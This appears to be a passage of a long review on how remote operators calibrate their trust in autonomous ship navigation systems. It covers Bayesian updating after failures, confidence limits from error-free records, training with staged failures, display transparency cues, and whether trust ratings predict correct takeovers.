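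Someone who gave every encounter equal weight would have a trust of 0.92 after the failure, not 0.80, so by that standard the operator overreacts. If T estimates reliability, high stakes don't justify the difference, because a failure's severity doesn't make it more likely to recur. The stakes should instead affect the threshold for taking over. But trust is also an attitude, and an operator who has just seen the ship head for a ferry may reasonably feel less comfortable leaving it in control.

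A better defence of the drop is that the system may have changed. Equal weighting assumes that the chance of failure is the same in every encounter, but a radar antenna can ice up and a camera lens can get dirty. A good record from before then describes equipment that no longer works as it did.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a sensor has degraded before an encounter. A sound system makes an error in 1% of encounters and a degraded one in 50%. The operator should expect the system to succeed about 98% of the time. If it then makes an error, the probability that the sensor has degraded is

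(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 50.5%

and the expected success rate for the next encounter falls to about 74%. That is a larger drop than the one in the Beta example, and entirely rational.

The slow recovery is harder to defend. With the same numbers, and ignoring new faults, five successes after the error would reduce the probability of a degraded sensor to about 3% and bring the expected success rate back above 97%. An operator who needed 120 successes to regain trust would be distrusting a system that had probably made an isolated error. Recovery should be slower if the fault comes and goes, or if it only appears in rare conditions that the next few encounters don't include.

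Trust also depends on the type of error. Biton and colleagues cite research in which failures on tasks that people find easy sharply reduced trust and reliance. This reaction can be reasonable even when the machine is good at hard tasks, because an easy error can reveal a weakness that the operator had not suspected. An operator who sees the ship miss a large ferry in clear weather has reason to doubt its detection of everything else. If it misses a small wooden boat with a weak radar echo, the operator should mainly lose trust in its detection of small boats.

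### What a clean record proves

Twenty encounters without an error may feel like good evidence, and in the Beta example they raise trust to 0.96. Statistically they prove little. If the system makes an error with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

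p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a navigation system handles 20 encounters without an error, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 13.9%. A system with that error rate would still handle 20 encounters without an error about 5% of the time, and a system with a 5% error rate would do so 36% of the time.

| Encounters without an error | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
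| 100 | 3.0% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A ship that had three conflicts a day would need seven weeks without an error to establish an error rate below 2%. The table gives upper limits, not best guesses. An operator who also knows that the software has passed thousands of simulated encounters can reasonably expect a much lower error rate, provided the simulations resemble the real traffic.

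One error in 21 encounters would raise the limit from about 14% to about 21%. It would also rule out the possibility that the system never fails, which an error-free record of any length leaves open.

The calculation overstates the strength of the evidence for two reasons. First, encounters are often not independent. If the container ship meets the same ferry on the same timetable twenty times, the twenty successes may provide little more evidence than one. Second, the total doesn't show which situations the system has faced. If only two of the twenty encounters involved several ships, the record for multi-ship traffic is two successes, which is compatible with an error rate of 78%. The system in the earlier example, which fails in 30% of multi-ship encounters, has a 37% chance of making no errors in its first twenty encounters.

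The operator's own count may also be wrong, because a poor plan can still end in a safe passage. An operator who treats only collisions and alarming near misses as failures will count such passages as successes.

### Software updates and new waters

A track record applies to a particular version of the software in particular conditions. When either changes, the operator has to decide how much of the old record still counts.

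The Beta model can represent this with a discount. If the operator gives the twenty earlier successes a quarter of their former weight after an update, those successes add 5 to *a* instead of 20, and trust falls from 0.96 to 0.90 before the new version has done anything. If the new version then fails once, trust drops to 0.60, compared with 0.80 without the discount. Statistically, five clean encounters are compatible with an error rate of up to 45%.

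How much operators should discount a ship's record after a software update depends on what the developers changed. The ship's record of choosing manoeuvres still applies if only the colours on the chart display are new, but a new method of predicting other ships' courses may make most of it irrelevant. Past failures can also stop being relevant. If an update has corrected the fault that made the ship miss small boats, an operator who still takes over near every fishing harbour is acting on an outdated record. Operators can't judge this from a version number, so they need to know which functions have changed. Developers can help by running recorded encounters through the new version and reporting where its decisions differ, though this only tests situations the ship has already met.

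A system's record can be misleading in new waters even when the software stays the same. Heavier traffic lowers the overall success rate of a system that is weak in multi-ship encounters. The new area may also have local customs, small craft or weather that the system has not faced. Months of success in a sheltered fjord would not address the concern of one officer in the Norwegian survey, who did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of over four metres unless it took the bad-weather route that crews use.

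Simply telling operators that the ship is reliable may not persuade them either. In a simulator experiment reported in *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, participants rode in an automated car and in a small automated vehicle for pavements. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the hardware and software of both were 100% reliable, but not all participants perceived them that way. The researchers put this down to differences in driving experience and preference. For a ship in new waters, a record broken down by type of traffic and weather would be more useful to the operator than an overall success rate.

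## What exposure to automation failures does

An operator who supervises a good navigation system may wait a long time to see it fail. If the system makes one error in 1,000 encounters and the ship has three encounters a day, the operator has a 37% chance of seeing no errors in the first 1,000 encounters, which take about eleven months. Slides from a National Academies event call failures "black swans" when they are so rare that the typical user never experiences one.

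Trainers who want operators to be ready for an automation failure have to stage it or describe it. Exposure means experiencing a failure, whether by accident at sea or by design in a simulator. Reading in the manual that the system can fail provides only information, which has a different effect from exposure.

### Distrust, knowledge and detection

After a failure, an operator may trust the system less in every situation, learn where it tends to fail, or notice the next failure sooner. A falling trust rating does not distinguish between these effects.

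Suppose an operator expects the container ship's system to be right 95% of the time in all traffic, when it is right in 98% of two-ship encounters and 70% of multi-ship ones. The operator then sees it choose a bad manoeuvre among three ferries. If the operator's trust drops to 85% in all traffic, it is 13 points too low for two-ship encounters and still 15 points too high for multi-ship ones. If the operator concludes that heavy traffic is the problem, and expects 95% and 75%, the errors shrink to 3 and 5 points. The operator may also start checking the radar between alerts and would then notice a degraded sensor sooner, so trust can follow the system's real capability more closely.

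Exposure to automation failures reliably improves operators' calibration only when it improves their knowledge of the automation or helps them detect failures faster. If it just lowers their trust in general, operators who trusted the system too much move closer to the right average level of trust by luck, while those who already trusted it too little become worse calibrated.

### Swerving cars

*How Can I Trust You?*, the driving-simulator experiment that found no effect of a failure's timing, also tracked trust and behaviour before and after the failure. Its 40 drivers had little or no experience of automated driving. Each made the same 33-kilometre motorway drive three times, taking about 15 minutes each time, in a car that kept its own lane and speed. They could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety.

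| Drive | Conditions | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Sunshine | Drove reliably |
| High risk | Heavy rain, poor visibility, half the driver's pay apparently at stake | Swerved slightly towards the lane marking four times |
| Failure | No added risk | Swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time, either early or late in the drive |

All drivers received full pay in the end. The experimenters asked them over an intercom eight times per drive, "How much do you trust the system at the moment?", and drivers answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They asked 10 and 90 seconds after events such as the swerves, and at similar points in the low-risk drive. The simulator counted how often drivers switched the automation off, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

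| | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Takeovers per drive | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were significant (p < 0.001). The researchers conclude that drivers adjusted both their trust and their reliance to the risk. But the high-risk drive combined bad weather with worse driving by the car, so drivers may have been reacting partly to the car's performance. The researchers also did not judge whether each takeover was right. The slight swerves were not critical in themselves, and a driver who took over at each one may have been prudent or may have overridden a car that was about to correct itself.

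Everyone drove the low-risk drive first. The researchers argue that this should have worked against their result, because trust usually grows with use.

The 20 drivers who experienced the failures early had significantly less trust after the first strong swerve. Their trust was already rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it kept rising until the sixth of the eight ratings. The researchers report that it recovered fully within the remaining eleven minutes or so of driving. With 20 people, they could have missed a small lasting loss.

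Drivers also watched the road more after the failure, but they returned to the video just as quickly, and by the end of the drive their monitoring was back where it had started. (The paper's conclusion describes monitoring as falling after a failure, which must be a slip, since the results show a rise.)

The researchers see slow recovery of trust as a problem, because drivers who hesitate to use the automation lose its benefits, and they suggest displays or tutoring to help. Arguably, though, trust recovered too quickly. Nobody had explained the swerves or repaired anything, so a few minutes of straight driving gave drivers little reason to go back to watching YouTube.

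The experiment did not test whether experiencing one failure helps people catch the next. The two strong swerves were the same kind of failure. Every driver had also already felt the car wobble in the high-risk drive, although the researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system.

### Warning people and letting the system fail

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) directly compared warnings with exposure to failures. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid sounded an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels and gas flows, but checking took mouse clicks and competed with two smaller tasks.

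The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half of them, the aid also failed during training, giving no alert for two of the ten faults. These students could hardly overlook the failures, because they logged every fault they noticed and the experimenter reviewed their results with them after each 20-minute unit.

The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last.

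| | Warned only | Warned and exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The groups were tiny (18% is two students out of eleven). Still, the difference at the first missed alarm is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.01) and suggests that the warning alone did little. One real failure during the test then brought the warned group up to the exposed group's level. The second fault was probably no easier to spot, because the exposed students did equally well on both. People seem most likely to overlook the first failure after the automation has performed well for a while, and experiencing one removes much of that risk.

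The benefit did not extend to the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students accepted it, split almost equally between the groups. Those who rejected it had checked an average of 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had the reverse result. Students who were given wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look around more while the aid was silent.

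So the students learnt which function could fail and watched that one. If exposure had simply made them distrustful, those who had met missed alarms would have doubted the diagnoses as well. Bahner and colleagues regard this as desirable because it is the functional specificity that Lee and See describe. It also means an operator can finish a course of staged failures well prepared for one kind of failure but unprepared for another.

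### When trust recovers and checking stays

A larger experiment from the same laboratory tested whether the effect lasts. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 88 engineering students used a newer version of the simulation, in which the aid made the repair itself once the student approved its diagnosis. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All 88 received one at the end, after either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses.

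| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Accepted it, no earlier failure | Accepted it, earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

The difference between the totals is significant (p < 0.03), but it is based on only eleven mistakes. The length of the correct run made no significant difference, so these results give no evidence that a longer run makes the first failure harder to catch. Both mistakes in the exposed group came after the longer run, which would be consistent with the protection wearing off, but two people are too few to establish that.

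Trust dropped sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but the increase in checking did not fade in the same way. Over the four half-hour blocks, students who had experienced the failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others, and the extra checking took no significant extra time. A researcher who had only the trust ratings would have wrongly concluded that the effect of the failure was fading.

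The drivers' extra monitoring disappeared within minutes. One likely reason is that they were allowed to watch a YouTube video, while the students were instructed to cross-check. A remote operator also has instructions, but a second ship that needs attention may be as distracting as the video was for the drivers.

Trainees can also look at the right information without taking it in. Of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had called up all of them, but four of those five could not correctly report what the readings were. An instructor who checks only whether trainees open the radar display would miss this problem.

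In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The later result doesn't contradict them, since two students exposed to failures still accepted the wrong diagnosis, but a fall from 20% to 5% would be valuable on a ship.

### What carries over to ships

The difference between functions probably carries over best to ships. A ship's navigation system can miss a small boat, or it can detect every vessel and propose a bad manoeuvre. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) similarly distinguish missing advice, which they link to complacency, from incorrect advice, which they link to automation bias. If navigators learn as the students did, practice at rejecting bad manoeuvres won't make them search for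 boats that the system has missed. The officers in Storfjorden came to the bridge only after an alert, so training built on scenarios like theirs would leave out cases where the system misses a boat.

The percentages are of little use for predicting how master mariners will behave, because they vary widely even among students using versions of one simulation. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), an earlier report of the 88-student experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey note that between 20% and 75% of participants accepted wrong diagnoses in the laboratory's previous studies.

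Checking the automation is harder at sea than in the newer simulation, where two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses. Readings alone cannot establish whether a manoeuvre is sound under the COLREGs, and the operator may have only a minute or two to decide.

Failures at sea can also be less obvious than failures on the road. A driver knows at once that the car has left its lane, but a poor plan for avoiding another ship may look sensible until the ships are close. An operator who doesn't recognise the failure learns nothing from it, so simulator training for ships needs a debriefing to point out what went wrong, much as the experimenter did for the students.

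Manzey and colleagues also caution that their laboratory had only hours to produce effects that take months or years to develop at work. On a ship with three conflicts a day, 20 good encounters take about a week. It is unclear whether an operator's trust would recover with the number of good encounters or with time, and whether the habit of checking would last through a quiet month.

There is little direct evidence from ships. If the participants in Poornikoo and colleagues' experiment did watch the ships less closely after the malfunction, they reacted in the opposite way to the drivers and students.

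### The Espoo project

The EU-funded project coordinated from Espoo would study a failure in the maritime task itself. It is still a plan: CORDIS sets out its aims and expected outcomes but no results. The study has three phases, all in a bridge simulator:

1. Participants navigate by hand, which gives a baseline.
2. They supervise an autonomous passage in which the system makes one deliberately flawed decision.
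3. Some of them take a training module on trust calibration.

The researchers will compare maritime officers with technically trained people from outside shipping, partly to advise companies on whom to recruit. Officers may recognise a bad manoeuvre sooner, while the technically trained group may better understand how software fails. The researchers can't randomly assign people to be officers, so the groups may also differ in age or familiarity with simulators. The manual phase should at least show how much of any difference comes from ship-handling skill.

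The project also plans to produce a Trust Calibration Operating Procedure, which would define when and how to intervene in a flawed decision. The procedure is modelled on "night orders", the written instructions that a captain leaves for the officers on watch overnight. For example, the operator might have to take over if the ship has not begun its turn by a set distance, however trustworthy the system seems. Such a rule could help an operator whose trust is badly calibrated, provided the distance is right.

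The researchers hope to derive thresholds for manual override from the experiment, but the best threshold also depends on the harm done by needless and missed takeovers, which would have to be estimated from other sources. The plan also places its only flawed decision before the module, so the researchers would need to add a second one afterward to find out whether the module helps people catch errors. By then all participants would have experienced a failure, so the comparison would measure what the module adds to exposure.

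### Do staged failures teach the wrong lesson?

A trainee who watches an instructor make the system fail may conclude that the system is no good, or may learn to recognise only the fault the instructor chose. There is evidence for both concerns. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) reports that people often underestimate imperfect automation, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (2025) describes an experiment with immediate performance feedback in which trust fell in both groups and did not follow the automation's changing reliability. The students who had trained with missed alarms accepted the wrong diagnosis as readily as everyone else, which suggests that they had learned to recognise only that type of fault.

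The number of failures in training can cause trouble by itself. Suppose trainees see the ship's system fail in two encounters out of ten and carry that rate over to real two-ship encounters, where it fails in 2%. With the quick check described earlier, which passes 95% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones, a plan that passes has a 0.4% chance of being bad. A trainee who starts from 20% would put it at

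(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 5%

At the example's 2% threshold, this trainee would override every two-ship plan, including those that looked fine. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees that the failure rate in training is inflated and giving them the estimated real rate. Making failures more frequent also does not fully prevent inattention. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

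Bahner and colleagues address the second worry by recommending training on every automated function and the ways it can fail. For a ship, that would include failing to detect a boat, wrongly predicting another vessel's course and choosing a poor manoeuvre. Seeing several kinds of failure, mixed with successes in similar traffic, can show trainees where the system's limits lie, whereas a single failure shows only that it can fail. The recommendation is a sensible inference from the two process-control experiments, in which the learning stayed narrow. But neither experiment tested a varied programme, so they cannot show whether one would help with a fault the training had not covered.

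Showing trainees varied failures won't prevent general distrust unless they also see sound plans that look wrong, such as a stand-on vessel holding its course while a ferry approaches. The students' results are mildly reassuring because their trust recovered and the extra checking took little time. However, neither experiment's results show how often students exposed to failures rejected correct diagnoses, so the effect on disuse of the automation is unknown.

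An exam made up only of failures would hide that cost, because a trainee could pass it by taking over every time.

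## Which interface cues change trust and interventions

Even a well-trained remote operator has to judge the ship's plan from a screen. A cue is anything on the display that the operator uses to judge how far to rely on the system. Designers include some cues for this purpose, such as a warning that a camera has failed, but other cues are accidental. For example, an operator might trust a system more because its chart redraws smoothly.

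The vessels the system has detected, its reasons for a manoeuvre and its stated confidence can help an operator judge whether its plan is correct, because they can differ between good plans and bad ones. A polished interface, realistic graphics and a human-sounding voice make the system seem competent, and they may reflect how careful the manufacturer is in general. But they can't help an operator tell a good plan from a bad one on the same ship, because they are the same whether or not the system has detected, for example, a fishing boat behind a ferry.

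### A test for a calibrating cue

A cue calibrates trust only if it raises trust when the system is right and lowers it when the system is wrong. Suppose the container ship's display draws a ring around every vessel that the system has detected. When the plan is sound, every vessel has a ring. When the plan is bad because the system has missed the fishing boat, the boat appears on the camera picture without one. Another manufacturer leaves out the rings and gives the chart realistic 3D graphics. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, might change like this:

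| | Rings around detected vessels | Realistic graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | 4.5 → 5.5 | 4.5 → 5.5 |
| Plan is bad | 4.5 → 2.5 | 4.5 → 5.5 |

With the rings, operators trust sound plans three points more than bad ones, but with the graphics they still trust both equally.

An overall average would hide this. If 48 of 1,000 plans are bad, as in the earlier example, average trust rises to 5.4 with the rings and 5.5 with the graphics. An experiment in which the system was always right would show no difference between the two displays.

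The same test applies to takeovers. A calibrating cue should lead operators to intervene more often when they need to and less often when they don't, raising both sensitivity and specificity. A cue that only reassures them raises specificity but lowers sensitivity.

The rings pass the test only when the error is a missed vessel. If the system has detected every vessel but chosen a dangerous turn, all the rings are in place, and an operator who finds them reassuring will trust the bad plan more. Some cues are harder to classify. A cue that raised trust by one point in sound plans and a fifth of a point in bad ones would improve resolution but still make bad plans slightly more believable.

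### Seven navigators and a red line

In *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023) studied a display with very few cues. The participants, deck-officer students with at least two years at sea, imagined they were in charge of eight ships from a remote operation centre.

These sessions were probably part of the Storfjorden experiment, which Brandsæter and Madsen reported in 2024. Both papers describe seven participants, eight scenarios on a coastal ferry route, four poor plans and a dotted red line that showed the proposed route without explaining it. The 2023 paper doesn't confirm the overlap, but it is safer to treat the two papers as one small study than as two separate studies that agree. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of the poor plans would have caused a collision.

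After the last scenario, participants answered each question by marking a point on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100%:

| Question | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the suggestions | 60% | 20–88% |
| Reliability | 61% | 19–98% |
| Trustworthiness | 58% | 32–71% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16–75% |
| Ease of understanding how it reached a suggestion | 59% | 21–78% |
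| Understanding of how it builds its picture of the traffic | 40% | 11–69% |

The accuracy scores are marks on a line from "very bad" to "very good", not estimates of how many suggestions were right. Two people said that no suggestion had been misleading, although half were poor. (The published answers to that question add up to eight for seven participants, so the count may be slightly off.)

Participants who found the reasoning easier to understand also rated the suggestions as more accurate. The correlation, calculated from the published scores, is 0.89, which is unlikely to be chance even with seven people. Yet everyone had received the same eight suggestions. Perhaps feeling that they understood the reasoning made the suggestions seem more accurate, or perhaps some participants gave higher ratings overall.

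In one scenario, the bare line did not show enough for participants to understand the plan. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and participants thought the system meant to turn to port and pass ahead of both. The route actually passed behind the nearer ship, then turned to port to leave more room for the other. The plan was one of the poor ones, so taking over because of this misreading would have been correct, but for the wrong reason. With a sound plan, the same misreading would lead to a needless takeover. Five of the seven participants said suggestions were much harder to understand when the system was taking more than one ship into account.

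When asked how to improve the display, all seven participants wanted a trial function that would fast-forward the encounter and show the outcome. Four wanted to know which COLREGs rules the system was applying and why, three wanted the system to mark the ships it had considered, and two wanted a ranked list of alternatives. A trial function would have prevented the misreading of the red line. But if it uses only the vessels the system has detected, it will show a clear passage through the position of a boat the system has missed.

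The study identifies what these navigators wanted to know, but it cannot show whether any cue changes trust, because everyone used the same display. The navigators also gave only one set of ratings, at the end, which covered good and poor suggestions together.

### Showing more of the system's reasoning

Showing the operator everything at once could be as unhelpful as showing only a line. In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023), the designers therefore divided the information into layers that they could add to a radar display:

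- Decision: the planned track for the next 18 minutes, the next change of course or speed, and whether the ship intends to give way.
- Analysis: the ship on a collision course in red, other ships that affect the manoeuvre in orange, the type of encounter, the room available to manoeuvre, and the factors behind the choice of a safe speed.
- Acquisition: every target the system has detected, its type, and the condition of the sensors.

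The display starts with the decision because a supervisor first needs to know whether the ship will avoid the collision. The analysis and sensor data then help explain the decision. When a stand-on ship holds its course, the operator may not be able to tell whether the system has detected a ferry. Marking the ferry in red would remove this ambiguity.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. According to van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making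 in human-machine teams*, adds that situation awareness improved and that participants preferred the analysis layer, which showed collision risks and intended paths. No level of transparency was clearly best for performance.

That is encouraging for designers who worry that extra information will overload the operator. But the study measured situation awareness, workload and task performance, not trust. The navigators' task was also to interpret the display, which is only part of deciding whether to take over. A navigator who can report that the system will turn 12 degrees to starboard because of the ship shown in red understands the plan but may not have judged whether it is good.

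The researchers prepared 70 traffic situations, varying the type of encounter, the traffic density, the presence of land and the room to manoeuvre. They did not vary whether the system's decision was right, and they left out technical failures. "High complexity" meant that obstacles ruled out some manoeuvres. In each situation, the ship was in direct conflict with at most one other vessel, so the situations did not include the simultaneous conflicts that can make the COLREGs contradict one another.

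### A television, a projector and a headset

An immersive display surrounds the operator with a picture of the sea but adds no information about whether the ship's plan is right. *Exploring the Impact of Immersion on Situational Awareness and Trust* (Gregor, 2023) compared three ways of monitoring a simulated container ship in Arctic ice, where three small uncrewed boats and a drone assisted the ship. Participants looked around through the ship's cameras on a large television, on a curved projection screen or in a virtual-reality headset. The console showed the same navigational information in all three setups.

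Of the 39 participants, 28 came from a university's pool of student volunteers, and only two reported any boating or flying experience. Participants used all three displays for about eight minutes each, in an order that varied between groups. About every two minutes, they answered a question about the situation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the ship's ability to navigate safely, giving nine trust ratings per person.

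Average trust was highest with the television, but the display had no significant overall effect on trust. In follow-up comparisons between pairs of displays, trust was significantly higher with the television than with the projector. However, Gregor made three such comparisons in each of six overlapping versions of the data, so a few could have been significant by chance. The evidence is slightly better for the first rating in each session, when participants trusted the ship more with the television than with either of the other displays. Perhaps a familiar screen raises trust at first, but the effect soon fades.

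The comparison also confounds immersion with image quality. The projector was more than 20 years old and had a dim picture with poor contrast. If participants trusted the ship less when they used the projector, they may have been reacting to how little they could see.

Gregor recommends a projector-style display, partly because trust ratings with it were closest to the middle of the scale. He considers middling trust appropriate because the ship might hit ice. However, he describes no planned navigation error and reports no failure rate to compare the ratings with. If the ship always handled the ice well, the higher ratings with the television may have been better calibrated.

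Participants who found the projector or headset easier to use also tended to trust the ship more, though the correlation was not significant for the television. A display's ease of use doesn't indicate how well the ship avoids ice, so these participants may have trusted the ship for the wrong reason. Equally, people who were comfortable with the equipment may have followed the situation better and had good reason to be confident. With the two more immersive displays, participants who answered the situation questions faster and more accurately also trusted the ship more, which fits the second explanation.

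Participants also took more than twice as long to accept a question with the headset as with the other displays, partly because they might be looking away from the console and have to bring the pointer back. This delay matters when an operator has only a minute or two to judge a plan.

### What operators of uncrewed vessels look for

For her thesis, Lynch interviewed 11 people about trusting uncrewed vessels, five of whom had not operated one. When she sorted their comments by subject, display information came up most often, with 83 references, 42% of them negative. System faults and other technical conditions had 75 references, 64% of them negative. Some of the negative references probably came from the interview questions, which asked directly about distrust and whether information could be deceptive.

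Most of the operators' concerns were about whether to believe the data. One operator said that satellite positions in the eastern Mediterranean could be wrong by up to a mile. Another had taken a vessel through an anchorage with "useless" cameras and had never been so stressed at work. When a vessel's AIS stopped working, its operator still believed the reported position but distrusted much of the other information. Earlier experiments had conflicting results on whether distrust spreads from one function to another. In this case it spread, but not to all the information the operator received.

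Participants wanted to know how old the information was. Showing the age of each reading counts as a calibrating cue, at least for this kind of fault, because it gives the operator a reason to trust fresh data and doubt stale data. A chart that keeps moving the ship smoothly forward after the link has failed would encourage the operator to trust stale data.

They also wanted several sources to compare, such as radar, AIS and cameras, or a small drone that could look at the vessel from above. Lynch found 27 passages that supported this. But the sources have to be independent, unlike the two positions that the alarm on the *Royal Majesty* compared.

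Only one interview passage supported showing what a collision-avoidance system is avoiding and why, the kind of explanation researchers have studied most. The number of mentions is a poor measure of how much a cue would help, and many of these operators had more experience with unreliable sensors and communication links than with automatic collision avoidance. Still, the interviews suggest that explaining a manoeuvre won't satisfy an operator who doubts the data behind it.

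### Do explanations calibrate or persuade?

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships and concluded that greater transparency helps operators calibrate their trust. They argue that operators are less likely to misunderstand a system when they can see what it is doing and why. But explaining a plan may also make it more convincing, even when the plan is bad. Only experiments in which the system is sometimes wrong can settle this, and few of the ship studies are experiments of this kind.

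*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants did a simplified ship-avoidance task with an imperfect aid that recommended manoeuvres. In the first, participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better when instructions explained which features of the encounter it used.

Better performance does not prove better calibration, because following a good aid more often helps on average even if people can't tell when it is wrong. Suppose an aid is right in 87 of 100 encounters, and that rejecting its advice is the right decision only in the other 13. An explanation leads people to follow 90% of all recommendations, good and bad alike, instead of 80%:

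| In 100 encounters | Follow 80% | Follow 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72 | 80 |
| Good recommendations rejected | 17.4 | 8.7 |
| Bad recommendations followed | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Total cost if following a bad one is 50 times as bad | 537 | 594 |

People make more correct decisions, but total harm rises by about a tenth. Determining whether the explanation in the experiment calibrated trust would require knowing how often people followed good advice and how often they followed bad advice.

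The 87% comes from an earlier experiment with a similar task by Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021). In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) added a confidence rating to some of the aid's recommendations, based on how difficult the encounter was. Following the aid led to wider passing distances, but the ratings neither increased how often people followed it nor made their manoeuvres safer. A good confidence cue should make people follow the aid more in easy encounters and less in hard ones, which could leave overall use much the same but should make manoeuvres safer. There is therefore little sign that participants used the ratings in this way.

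A confidence rating also covers only the difficulties the system can recognise. A navigation system that has missed the fishing boat treats the encounter as an easy one with a single ferry, and may report high confidence when the operator most needs a warning.

The studies of displays differ in whether the system could be wrong and in what the researchers measured:

| Study | Cue | Wrong system decisions | Main outcomes |
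|---|---|---|---|
| Madsen and colleagues | Proposed route, the same for everyone | Poor plans in 4 of 8 scenarios | Trust and understanding, once at the end |
| van de Merwe and colleagues | Four levels of transparency | Not part of the planned variation | Situation awareness, workload, task performance |
| Gregor | Three levels of immersion | None planned | Trust, situation awareness, workload |
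| Pharmer and colleagues (2022) | Confidence rating | Yes, imperfect aid | Following advice, passing distance |
| Pharmer and colleagues (2025) | Explanation in the instructions | Yes, imperfect aid | Following advice, performance |

In a survey from 2025 and 2026, an assistant showed how much importance it gave to speed and rudder. The assistant's advice was always right, so this survey also can't settle the question.

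Research on another supervisory task gives the objection some support. In *Deciphering automation transparency*, participants chose which of several uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission, and both the displayed information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate, but made participants worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate. Additional information increased trust, which is good only if the increase was limited to cases where trust was warranted. The task did not involve steering a ship or avoiding a collision, so these effects may be larger or smaller in ship navigation.

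Transparency has therefore not yet been shown to calibrate trust on ships, though there is better evidence that it helps navigators understand what the system is doing. There is also no direct proof that explanations lead remote operators to accept bad plans, but designers have reason to choose explanations carefully.

An explanation that cites a rule may be especially persuasive. *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) tested one aid that considered only which turn would leave the most distance between the ships, and another that also considered efficiency and procedure. In the 2021 experiment, Pharmer and colleagues tried to change people's reluctance, found earlier, to follow an aid that contradicted the rules of the road. A message such as "Giving way under Rule 15" could overcome that reluctance when an unusual-looking plan is sound.

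The same message would also be true of a plan that passes safely behind the ferry but hits the fishing boat. The operator can't spot the error from the rule, because the system has applied the rule correctly to the traffic it has detected. A missing ring around the boat is more useful, since the operator can compare it with the raw camera picture and see what the system has left out.

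## Whether trust ratings predict correct interventions

A remote operation centre could ask its operators to rate their trust in the navigation system on every watch. Managers might then use the answers to choose who needs more training, or which ship needs a second operator. Whether that makes sense depends on what the ratings predict:

- How often operators intervene. People who give low ratings might take over more often than people who give high ones.
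- When they intervene. An operator might take over sooner when their own rating is low, or respond late when it is high.
- Whether they are right to intervene. Ratings might distinguish operators who catch bad plans and leave sound ones alone from operators who don't.

Most research examines how often people rely on automation. Far fewer experiments have scored whether they were right to rely on it, and hardly any of those involved ships.

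### From a rating to a safe passage

The argument for treating trust ratings as a safety measure has three premises:

1. Ratings track trust. An operator who trusts the system more gives it a higher rating.
2. Trust drives reliance. An operator who trusts the system more leaves it in control more often.
3. Calibrated trust yields correct interventions. An operator whose trust matches what the system can do takes over when necessary and not otherwise.

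A rating alone does not show whether an operator's trust is calibrated. Inferring safety from ratings also requires knowing how well the system handles the traffic around it and what rating would suit that performance.

### Do ratings track trust?

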